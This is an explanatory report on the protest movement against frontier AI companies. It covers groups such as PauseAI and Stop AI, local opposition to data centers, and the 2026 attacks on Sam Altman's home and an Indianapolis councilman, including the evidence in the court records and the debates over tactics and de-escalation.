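# Protest and violence against frontier AI companies: tactics, ethics and de-escalation

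## The movement against frontier AI and its range of tactics

The protest movement against frontier AI is a loose set of groups that oppose the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It began in 2023. Some members think superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could kill everyone. Others object to AI's effects on jobs and the balance of power. A far larger number object to data centers, the buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run their models. Most of what they do is lawful. A few have broken the law openly and without violence, usually by blocking an office door. In 2025 and 2026, people also threatened or attacked AI executives, their offices and politicians who had backed data centers. The known suspects were outsiders to the organized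 groups or had been expelled from one.

### How the movement arose

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The laboratories did not pause. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and others complained that the signatories were promoting a science-fiction scenario and neglecting harm AI was already doing. Opponents of the industry still disagree about which harms deserve attention.

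Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software firm, founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May. The letter inspired the name, and the Future of Life Institute is now the group's largest funder, according to Fortune (2026). PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, its supporters protested in thirteen countries ahead of an international AI summit in Seoul. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, leads PauseAI US, a separate organization. Some people who had met on PauseAI's chat server thought the group's methods were too polite, and in 2024 they founded Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area to try sit-ins and blockades.

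Local opposition to data centers grew up mostly apart from these groups and soon became much larger. The most commonly cited figures come from Data Center Watch, a research firm that sells reports on the political risks to such projects. S&P Global cites an early count of at least 188 activist groups, and Fortune (2026) gives the firm's figure for the end of 2025 as 396. By the end of March 2026, Data Center Watch (2026) had found 833 groups in 49 states. Its estimate for the second quarter, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), was 843, in every state except Hawaii. The total roughly doubled in three months and then hardly changed. Some of that jump may reflect how the firm finds groups rather than how many formed.

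Totals vary with the counting method. Three campaign organizations, which have an interest in a high count, searched Facebook and found 268 local groups. They estimated that more than 360,000 people had mobilized in 37 states, according to OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026).

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly the scale of the whole previous year. In the second quarter, they blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion. The third-quarter figure comes from a different tracker, Relae, which counts only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community pushback stopped 16 projects that quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans,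 and developers withdrew the other five. The two series can't be combined into one trend because the first includes delayed projects, which may still be built.

The campaigns have also reached state politics. Legislators proposed statewide moratoriums (temporary bans on construction) in 14 states early in 2026, and Maine's came within one House vote of passing. Another 40 moratoriums passed around the country on election day in November. Nine states, which hold 41% of the country's planned data center capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). The effect on building is much less clear. Cleanview, which tracks construction by satellite, found that developers started 28% less capacity in the third quarter than in the record spring quarter, but October was the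 second-biggest month it has recorded.

### Three grievances

News coverage tends to treat all this as one backlash against AI, but the people in it want different things.

Extinction risk is the founding concern of PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI wants a global halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control, and it proposes an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It doesn't object to AI as such, and its volunteers use AI models to translate its website. Stop AI goes further, committing itself to "a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence" in a public statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a forum post from the time of a threat against the company in 2025. A government could in principle meet PauseAI partway, for example with safety tests, because a pause comes with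 a condition for ending it, whereas a permanent ban leaves much less to bargain over.

Worry about jobs and concentrated power seems to have no protest group of its own on the scale of PauseAI, but it appears within groups that formed for other reasons. PauseAI welcomes people whose main fear is for democracy, provided they want a pause. Stop AI's current leader has floated a global general strike, to take place before AI has replaced so many workers that withholding labor loses its force. Unions have also taken up the issue. Hollywood's screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over AI and won contract limits on its use, though their dispute was with film studios, not AI laboratories. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI is reordering labor markets and institutional authority, creating conditions that have historically accompanied the onset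 of political violence.

Local opponents of data centers have more concrete concerns about noise, farmland, water and electricity bills. They usually demand a moratorium or ask a council not to rezone a particular piece of land. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, records that Santa Fe County in New Mexico paused new construction for 18 months, and that Independence County in Arkansas did so through 2031 although nobody had proposed a project there. Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson (2026), in *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next*, draw on interviews with 25 participants in these fights. Asked who they were up against, many named local and county officials first, and others named developers. Technology companies seemed distant to them, and one said the industry was "not really a player at the local level." Only some interviewees looked beyond the local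 project to executives promoting superintelligence.

Yet only 8% of Americans who say they oppose data centers live near one, according to a survey reported in Fortune (2026). This may be partly because residents often fight centers that have not been built yet. But such a low figure also suggests that many people see data centers as a symbol of AI in general.

Resolving one grievance can leave another untouched. A town that wins its moratorium has what it wanted, even if the developer builds in the next county, but almost nothing has changed for someone worried about extinction. Some opponents fit none of these descriptions. Anti-Tech Resistance, a group that started in France in 2022, rejects all industrial technology, including AI. *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025), by the Soufan Center, a security research group, lists ethical,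 environmental, economic and religious motives among opponents of AI and finds no single ideology behind them.

### From rallies to violence

The mildest and most common tactic is the lawful rally. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross, London. PauseAI's British branch, which helped organize the march, describes it in *One year of PauseAI UK* as the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. Opponents of data centers have protested on a larger scale, holding 142 protests in 42 American states on one weekend in July 2026.

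A hunger strike is also usually lawful, but the protester suffers physically to show how serious they are. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and called on the company to stop developing more powerful AI.

Disruptive tactics, which can be legal or illegal, stop other people from going about their business. Members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them for it. Such a blockade is also civil disobedience, which is open, nonviolent lawbreaking that aims to change a law or policy. People who practice it usually accept the legal penalty. Someone who cuts a cable at night and hopes to get away with it is not practicing civil disobedience, even if nobody gets hurt, because they aren't acting openly.

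Driverless taxis have attracted both disruption and property damage. Activists learned that placing a traffic cone on a car's hood confuses its sensors and makes it stop without damaging it, and "coning" became an established protest tactic in San Francisco, according to The Soufan Center (2026). Others have sabotaged the cars of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. In the costliest recent case in Europe, the Vulkangruppe, a clandestine German network, attacked Tesla's car plant at Grünheide in 2024 and halted production for several days. Tesla estimated the damage at several hundred million euros, according to the research center ICCT, which attributes at least 13 attacks on infrastructure since 2011 to the network. These examples are imperfect because neither robotaxis nor car plants are frontier AI laboratories.

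Political violence is physical harm to people, or the threat of it, for a political purpose. The best-known case is the firebomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on April 10, 2026. Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had voted for a data center. Threats alone can drive people from public life. The Miami Herald reported that Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, resigned in May 2026 over death threats that she tied to a data center project for OpenAI and Oracle. Her board had voted against rezoning the land.

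### Disputed lines

People disagree about where violence begins, most often over property damage. PauseAI counts it as violence and also forbids its volunteers to break the law or obstruct anyone, which would rule out most property damage anyway. Stop AI blocks doors but also counts property damage as violence, according to *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by an advocate of reducing AI risk who warned AI companies about a former Stop AI leader in 2025. These are the main AI protest groups, and other views come mostly from outside them. Some environmental activists reserve the word "violence" for harm to people. Some philosophers accept that damaging property is violent but hold that a targeted, symbolic act of damage can still qualify as civil disobedience.

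The essay identifies one good reason for the narrow definition: English has no other word for violence against people only, and that concept is important. The reasons for the broad definition are more practical. Much of the public already uses it, and a semantic argument will not rescue the reputation of a movement that people think of as violent. Owners may use force to defend their property, so an attack on a building can turn into a fight. Arson is also hard to commit without some risk to whoever is inside. The essay would still exclude graffiti, because it involves no force. These reasons support avoiding property damage more than they show that it belongs in the same category as shooting at someone. The definitions above use separate terms for the two, which preserves the difference without excusing either.

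A lawyer for Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the attack on Altman's home, has made the same argument in court. Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama meant to kill, but the lawyer said they had overcharged "a property crime, at best," KTVZ reported.

Which groups count as a movement's "radical flank" also depends on who is judging. Researchers on social movements use the term for the part of a movement that adopts more extreme tactics, or makes more extreme demands, than the rest. After the April attack, KRDO quoted one person as saying it was "not unusual" for movements of this kind to produce one. Stop AI is a radical flank to PauseAI on both tactics and demands. But a Stop AI organizer once remarked that many people in the industry see PauseAI itself as radical, though the general public would not. It is doubtful whether a lone attacker belongs to any flank. PauseAI said in its *Statement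 on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, held no role and attended no events.

A radical flank effect is the change that a movement's radical wing causes in support for its moderates. Officials may become more willing to deal with a group that gets permits and sends polite letters once a more disruptive group appears, or the public may associate the two groups and turn against both. Much of the argument over tactics in the movement against frontier AI comes from different guesses about which outcome is more likely.

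De-escalation covers the words, rules and policies people use to try to keep a conflict from turning violent. Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate group, sends trained de-escalators in white high-visibility vests to its larger actions to keep tense situations calm. PauseAI asks its protesters to pledge to remain nonviolent and obey the law. De-escalation also includes what people do away from protests, such as how executives and critics talk about each other and how a group responds when one of its members starts to frighten the others.

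### What kinds of evidence there are

Police and court records provide the most reliable facts about the attacks, but they cover very few cases. *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, from the Counter Extremism Project, a policy organization, cautions that the allegations from April 2026 still await judgment in court and that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. Intelligence bulletins are weaker evidence. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* describes one that said extremists were likely interested in attacking AI data centers but acknowledged a lack of specific information on any plans. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) objects to such documents on political grounds, arguing that officials who label protest as extremism make it easier to silence critics and to free technology companies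 from democratic limits.

The history of Stop AI shows in detail how a nonviolent group handled a member it came to fear. But it is one small group, and most of the account comes from people with a stake in how the events are seen. In a trial, lawyers test claims by cross-examination, a check that few other sources can match, but a jury decides a single case under local law and gives no reasons.

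Past campaigns offer many more cases, but they are hard to compare with the movement against frontier AI. The best-known research on nonviolence, by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers movements for independence or regime change, which differ from a campaign to regulate an industry. Experiments can isolate a cause because researchers randomly assign which protest each person reads about, but they mostly measure first reactions to a short text rather than what people do months later.

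Surveys reach the most people, but their results depend heavily on wording. *After Playing the Villain in the Midterms, Data Center Operators Regroup* (Clark, 2026) reports on a poll from Salute, a company that sells services to data centers, in which 27% of Americans said they would oppose a new center in their region. Only 21% did when the question mentioned competition with China. *The Ultimate Arc of Outrage Resources Guide* (Schuller, 2026) cites a poll for Heatmap Pro from around the same time that found 71% against a data center near where they live. The difference between "in your region" and "near where you live" may account for some of the gap.

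The public statements of industry leaders and their critics are easy to collect and date. It is harder to show that a particular statement moved a particular person to act, and a suspect's reading list is not enough to prove it. Moral arguments about lawbreaking depend heavily on how likely one thinks it is that AI will kill everyone, and experts disagree widely about that. Research on threats draws mostly on people who attacked or whom police caught beforehand, which leaves out the many who talk in the same way and never act.

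## What police and court records show about the attacks

In one week of April 2026, someone shot at an Indianapolis councilman's front door, a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and a gun went off near the same home. Investigators have direct evidence of a motive connected with data centers in the first case and with AI in the second. They have announced no motive in the third.

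None of the three cases has led to a reported conviction, so the strength of the evidence for each claim matters. To get an arrest warrant, an FBI agent needs only probable cause, a reasonable basis for thinking that someone committed a crime. To deny bail on public safety grounds, a California judge needs clear and convincing evidence of danger. A jury needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict. The firebomb case has met the first two standards. According to public reports, the other two cases have not gone beyond the police.

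### The attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters

Cameras recorded both scenes, so the sequence of events is the firmest part of the case. Alexis Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), the sworn statement an FBI agent used to seek the federal arrest warrant, reproduces the images. At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, a man threw a lit incendiary device at two neighboring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he ran away. At about 5:00 a.m., a man arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. San Francisco police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the scene and found incendiary devices, fuel, a lighter and a document on him. Nobody was injured in either attack.

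Moreno-Gama denies all state charges. But in the hearings reporters have covered, his lawyers argued about what he intended and how ill he was, and did not suggest that police had the wrong man.

He faces state and federal prosecutions. The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eight state charges over the house and three over the headquarters. One count of attempted murder concerns Altman and the other a security guard who was at the house that night, as Gold (2026) reported in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm, and Villalobos does not mention a gun in the complaint.

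The two cases require prosecutors to prove different things. The federal property charge covers anyone who maliciously uses fire or explosives to damage, or try to damage, a building or other property used in interstate commerce. A jury could convict Moreno-Gama on that charge without deciding whether he wanted anyone to die. Attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill, and the lawyers have mostly argued in public about whether he had that intent.

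### The evidence of intent

The strongest evidence for the prosecution is the document, which has three parts. In the first, according to Villalobos, the author gave his name as Daniel Moreno-Gama, wrote that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman, and said he had to set an example if he was going to urge others to kill. He also listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to AI executives, board members and investors. The second part is about the danger of human extinction from AI, and the third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

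The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes the first part of what the man wrote as an admission, but it reads more like a plan. Someone who writes "killed/attempted to kill" and adds a letter to be used if the victim lives probably doesn't know yet how the attack will end. A plan may hurt him more with a jury than an admission would, because what a person wrote beforehand is better evidence of intent than what he said after his arrest.

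State prosecutors also say that he brought a gun, ammunition, a knife and a list of targets from Texas, and that he chose an hour when Altman would be asleep. At a bail hearing on May 12, prosecutor Heather Trevisan said it was luck that nobody died. She said he had planned for weeks and wanted either to kill the people in the house or to "flush them out" and kill them as they left, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

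This account has gaps. The fire got no further than the gate, and 1News (2026) reported in the week of the attack that officials had not said whether Altman was at home. Villalobos lists no gun among the items police took from Moreno-Gama when they arrested him. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a hotel housekeeper found a firearm two days later in a room registered in his name. If that was his only gun, it is harder to believe that he was waiting to shoot people as they fled. However, he may have had the knife with him, and the agent did not have to list everything police seized.

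Public defender Diamond Ward called this a property crime. Her colleague Nuha Abusamra asked the judge whether the court would treat it the same way if the house belonged to an ordinary person and not a billionaire. Trevisan called the suggestion of special treatment "offensive and untrue." The defense asked for Moreno-Gama's release or bail of $10,000, but Judge Kenneth Wine sided with the prosecution and kept him in jail. Wine thought it extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently." He was deciding only whether it was safe to release Moreno-Gama, not whether he had tried to commit murder.

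### Psychosis and belief

The defense has described Moreno-Gama's mental state in more detail as the case has gone on. In April, Ward spoke of an acute mental health crisis and a history of autism and mental illness. At the bail hearing, she said he had been a normal 20-year-old who attended community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record until his mental health declined. She said he had sought treatment for problems that included psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack, and had more than one diagnosis. By July, she was saying he had been in acute psychosis during the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

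District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said early on that there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw somebody who "understood what he believed his mission to be," according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, which covered the defendant's first federal hearing. Her claim about mental illness now looks hard to defend, because the court heard in July that he has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, a California procedure in which a judge can suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. His lawyers were seeking diversion in June, Maxwell wrote, but in July they said they were not pursuing it for the time being.

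A diagnosis doesn't establish his state of mind that night. The best evidence of that may be a doctor's report, but the defense blacked out most of it before giving it to prosecutors. Trevisan complained that this was misleading. Ward answered that the defense had turned over the part it meant to use and didn't have to turn over more until 30 days before trial. The public so far has only the defense's summary of the defendant's condition.

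People with psychosis can still plan for weeks, rent cars and book hotel rooms. They can also have political motives, because their fears may come from an argument that sane people are having. Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill and still kept him in custody as dangerous. In a California trial, his lawyers could use a mental disorder to argue that he never formed an intent to kill.

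He was probably worried about AI well before he saw a psychiatrist, since his messages on PauseAI's chat server went back two years. But an illness can also begin long before anyone diagnoses it. In the weeks before the attack, he published several essays about AI online, according to SFist (2026), relaying reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle. He wrote that many technology leaders lacked strong morals, and he cited Elon Musk's warnings about AI. It is impossible to tell from these records whether he would have attacked someone over a different subject if he had never come across arguments about extinction, and a trial is unlikely to settle it.

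### Links to groups and a possible accomplice

Moreno-Gama also posted on an open forum run by Stop AI. This shows that he had been exposed to the group's ideas and perhaps wanted its company, but it doesn't make him a member. Neither the federal complaint nor the district attorney's announcement alleges that any organization directed, paid or helped him. Federal prosecutors say he asked readers of the document to join a movement of his own.

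A phone call led police to consider that he might have been coordinating with somebody. Maxwell, again relaying the Chronicle, reported in June that they were trying to identify a young woman who phoned his San Francisco hotel on April 8 to request a late checkout for him. He had arrived there two days earlier. He spent the night of April 8 in Redding, in the far north of California, and returned to the hotel the next day. The authorities have not said why he went. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative who knew nothing of his plans might have made it. Maxwell mentioned no arrest or charge against the woman in the June report.

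Craig Missakian, the US attorney for Northern California, said in his office's announcement that it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Villalobos describes threats in the document to executives and investors, but no demand to a government. Federal law defines domestic terrorism without making it a separate crime, so the label would mainly affect the investigation and any sentence.

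### Where the two cases stand

In the federal case, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson placed Moreno-Gama in US Marshals custody and set a preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, for May 12. His federal lawyer did not ask for release, since the state was already holding him, but reserved the right to ask later. In the state case, he pleaded not guilty on May 5, Newsday (2026) reported. The state preliminary hearing was due on May 15, but the court moved it to August 19 after Moreno-Gama asked for more time.

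The press does not seem to have reported the outcome of the August hearing, or any step in the federal case after his first appearance. In July he still faced both sets of charges. The hearing matters because it would normally be his lawyers' first chance to cross-examine witnesses about what happened.

### The gunfire of April 12

Two days after the firebomb, at 2:56 a.m., San Francisco police answered a report of possible shots in Altman's neighborhood. Investigators learned that a car carrying two people had driven past a house around that time, and they traced the car's owner. They arrested a man and a woman and took three firearms from a home, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026). Police did not name Altman in the announcement or give a motive.

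Reporters connected the shooting to Altman. The San Francisco Standard, citing a police document, reported that the shot came from the passenger window of a car near Altman's property and that his security staff heard it. SFist described a car driving past shortly before 3 a.m., but Fox News (2026) relayed a version in which it stopped at 1:40 a.m.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone was targeting his home, although the company would have had reason to take a second attack seriously. The offense is consistent with that account. Police booked the pair for negligent discharge of a gun, which in California means firing it in a grossly careless way that could hurt someone, with or without an intended victim. Fox News wrote that the two had been "charged," but booking is only the record police make when they bring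 someone to jail, and a prosecutor decides afterward whether to file charges. No report of filed charges has appeared, nor has any sign that the two belonged to a group or had views on AI.

On this evidence, the gunfire should not count as an attack on an AI executive, although its timing and location made it look like one for about a day.

### The shooting at Ron Gibson's house

Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, had supported a data center in the city's Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood. Gibson said that shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, someone fired 13 rounds at his front door and left a note in a sealed plastic bag on the doorstep that read "No Data Centers." The shots woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* quotes him as saying that neither was physically harmed.

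Police responded around 9 a.m. and found evidence of gunfire. Photographs show the holes in the door. The time of the shooting, the number of shots and the discovery of the note come from Gibson's own statement. WFYI (2026) reported that police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" and that the FBI joined the investigation.

The note is direct evidence of a motive, and more explicit than the evidence in many political crimes, but it is anonymous. The writer may have lived near the site or come from elsewhere with a wider grievance against technology. Someone with a private grudge against Gibson could also have used the data center as cover, although no evidence suggests this. No arrest has been publicly reported, and without a suspect, nobody can say whether the gunman belonged to a campaign group.

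Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports widespread opposition to data centers across the county and describes the shooting as the first time that opposition had turned violent. If the aim was to frighten Gibson out of supporting the project, it failed, at least publicly, since he told reporters that evening that he still supported it.

The Indianapolis shooting on April 6 probably did not prompt the attack on Altman four days later. Moreno-Gama checked into his San Francisco hotel the day of the shooting, so he must have been on the road from Texas, or already in California, when someone fired at Gibson's door. Prosecutors say he had prepared for weeks before the drive.

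### Later threats and vandalism

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Anthropic employees had received threats, and in September someone ransacked an AI lab. Without further facts, neither incident is enough to judge much about the danger to people. Threats can come from one obsessive sender or dozens of strangers, and the number of messages is a poor guide to how many senders would act. The motive for ransacking the lab can't be inferred from the damage alone, because burglars and angry former employees can leave a building in the same state as political vandals. Counting the damage as part of the conflict over AI requires evidence of a link, such as a message, a claim of responsibility or a criminal charge.

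If the motive was political, the lab case would count as property damage. The federal charge against Moreno-Gama is also formally about property, but he is accused of setting fire to a gate with people nearby. A list with only the heading "property damage" would group a smashed computer with an attempted house fire.

### Why counting incidents says little

With numbers this small, a trend is almost impossible to detect. Two attacks, those on Gibson and Altman, have a stated motive. If such attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, a count of two gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 7.2 for the true average over the same period. A quiet year could follow a violent one without any change in the underlying danger. If attackers imitate each other, so that incidents cluster, that range is too narrow.

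The total also depends on what one counts. The events of April 10 could count as one attack, as two because there were two locations, or as 11 state charges and two federal ones. Including the gunfire of April 12 changes the figure for the week, as does leaving out Gibson on the grounds that a city councilman has no connection to frontier AI.

Threats are harder to count than attacks. The state charged what Moreno-Gama allegedly said at OpenAI's door as an attempted criminal threat, so it would appear in court statistics. Death threats drove a township treasurer in Michigan to resign, and the public learned of them because she spoke about them. In November 2025, around the time Sam Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, disappeared, OpenAI went into lockdown after a reported threat, without any attack on the company. Companies have reasons both to publicize threats and to keep them quiet, and a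 message sent to 50 employees might be counted as one threat or as 50. A rise in the total could mean more danger or just more people reporting threats.

Both sides in a criminal case also choose what to make public. Villalobos states in the complaint that it leaves out facts not needed to show probable cause. The first sentence of the federal press release presents as fact that Moreno-Gama threw the firebomb, and the reminder that he is presumed innocent comes near the end. The defense blacked out most of a medical report. None of this is improper, but most of what the public knows about Moreno-Gama's motive comes from a prosecutor's extracts or from his own lawyer's comments outside a courtroom.

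The largest gap in the records is the lack of any comparison with people who hold the same beliefs and hurt nobody. Court files can show what share of known attackers feared extinction from AI. Judging whether that fear makes people dangerous would require knowing how many people who have it go on to attack, and police keep no files on those who don't. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the public record contains one person accused of trying to kill an AI executive over the fear of extinction. The same problem applies to mental illness, because very few people with psychosis ever attack anyone. It also applies to opposition to data centers, since campaigners count hundreds of thousands of supporters and police are looking for whoever shot at one door.

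## How Stop AI has operated

Members of Stop AI have told reporters that they watched one of the group's founders change, and that in November 2025 he gave up on nonviolence and hit a colleague. He disappeared within days, so reporters have not been able to get his side of the story. Nobody has accused him of attacking a company.

### The split from PauseAI

Before Stop AI existed, Sam Kirchner ran social media accounts called "No AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that is as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. Kirchner had worked as an electrical engineering technician and studied neuroscience. In February 2024, he and PauseAI US held a lawful protest outside OpenAI. He had met Guido Reichstadter through PauseAI, and the two wanted to break the law openly, for instance by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI's leaders refused, and Holly Elmore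 of PauseAI US has said, "I kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

People close to Stop AI describe the split as more of a choice. Either way, the argument was about breaking the law, and both groups ruled out violence.

Reichstadter was the more experienced protester. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that in 2022 he held a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of Miami-Dade County's mayor, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He left two teenage children in Miami to work against AI in California. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that most of the small group once lived together in a West Oakland house. Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years, joined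 after meeting the two founders at a protest in support of Palestine.

### A plan with two routes to victory

Stop AI set out its demands and strategy in a public proposal. The group wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4 and dissolve the companies that build them. Governments would then slowly phase out any neural network trained with more than a trillion arithmetic operations. The proposal compares this limit to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson could perform 80 trillion operations every second, while the limit covers a network's entire training. Such a limit would allow little beyond classroom exercises. The group accepted that phasing out larger systems too quickly could cause infrastructure to collapse, but argued that this would still be better than extinction.

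The proposal has two theories of how to win, and they don't fit together well. In the first, 3.5% of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States, joins peaceful protests. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to overthrow governments. Stop AI justified using it by calling the US government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI.

In the second, a small group could "very easily stop" AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers, which would make recruiting 12 million people unnecessary. Stop AI's example was Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads. Stop AI credited it with ending new oil and gas licenses in Britain with the help of far less than 1% of the population, but offered no evidence that the roadblocks were the cause. Chaining an office door does not interrupt model training in a distant data center,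 and many engineers can work from home.

Remmelt Ellen, who advised the group, made a more modest case in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a commentary on one of its press releases. He thought a few people could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and attract attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities working together. His colleagues had cited a poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. Ellen noted that clicking an answer takes little commitment, and he expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly about the issue.

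The activists planned to get arrested for blocking the entrances and to return after each release until a court kept them in jail to await trial. They would then plead the necessity defense, the claim that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Ellen wrote that if they won, they might be free to keep blocking the entrances.

Much of Stop AI's approach comes from Gene Sharp, an American political scientist. The group's organizers consulted his 1973 book *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a catalogue of 198 methods that Pacific Sun's *Resistance.ai* compares to an army field manual. Stop AI's members have tried several of these methods, including sit-ins, nonviolent obstruction, hunger strikes, seeking imprisonment and the "reverse trial," in which defendants use the courtroom to accuse the other side.

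Stop AI has never had more than a handful of people ready to go to jail. A few determined people can carry out any of those five methods, but much of Sharp's catalogue consists of strikes, boycotts and other forms of noncooperation, which put pressure on an opponent only when many people take part. Reichstadter's favorite precedent also depended on mass participation. In *Day 16 hunger strike, Guido Reichstadter interviewed*, he pointed to the civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, where police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren, and said that it led directly to the Civil Rights Act.

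### Blockades at OpenAI

Stop AI's blockades began in September 2024, though press accounts usually date them from October. The group listed three actions in an invitation to its first scheduled trial: blocking the road outside one OpenAI office on September 12, and blocking the entrance to another on September 24 and October 21. Kirchner and Reichstadter faced charges over all three.

The group announced the October sit-in beforehand in a press release that put the probability of AGI causing human extinction at more than 99%. Some of the first criticism came from people who follow AI risk closely. One reader told Ellen that hardly any experts, even those worried about AI, believed this figure, and that it made the group look like cranks. Ellen broadly agreed with the feedback but defended the figure as an estimate of long-term risk.

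In the best-documented blockade, on February 22, 2025, Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors, and he and others sat down in front. The group had said that at least six people would risk arrest. Police arrested three, according to FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, and the company did not comment. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have disrupted much work, but a jury convicted Kaufmyn over it in June 2026.

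Stop AI was hostile even to people who shared its fears. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the research on AI safety, and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that oversees Anthropic. Two months later a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, which reports both incidents, calls the group's approach to the rest of the field "extremely adversarial." The interruptions probably made it harder for Stop AI to recruit people who already thought AI was dangerous.

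The group's tone was also getting darker. Stop AI (2025) announced a two-hour protest in July with the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" and promised to protest against OpenAI "until our death."

### The hunger strike outside Anthropic

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters at the start of September 2025, taking only vitamins and electrolytes and counting the days on a chalkboard. He wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the danger of extinction and call for an end to the technology's development. "Let us act as if this emergency is real," he wrote in a post quoted by The San Francisco Standard (2025). Within days Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London.

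Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Neither company had responded.

A skeptic replying to Reichstadter's statement, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, had predicted something close to this. He argued that a hunger strike can work by coercing an opponent or by attracting public attention. He thought this one could not coerce Anthropic and would attract attention almost entirely from people who already agreed. He was right about coercion but too pessimistic about attention, since Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets covered the protest. Nobody seems to have measured whether the coverage changed any reader's mind.

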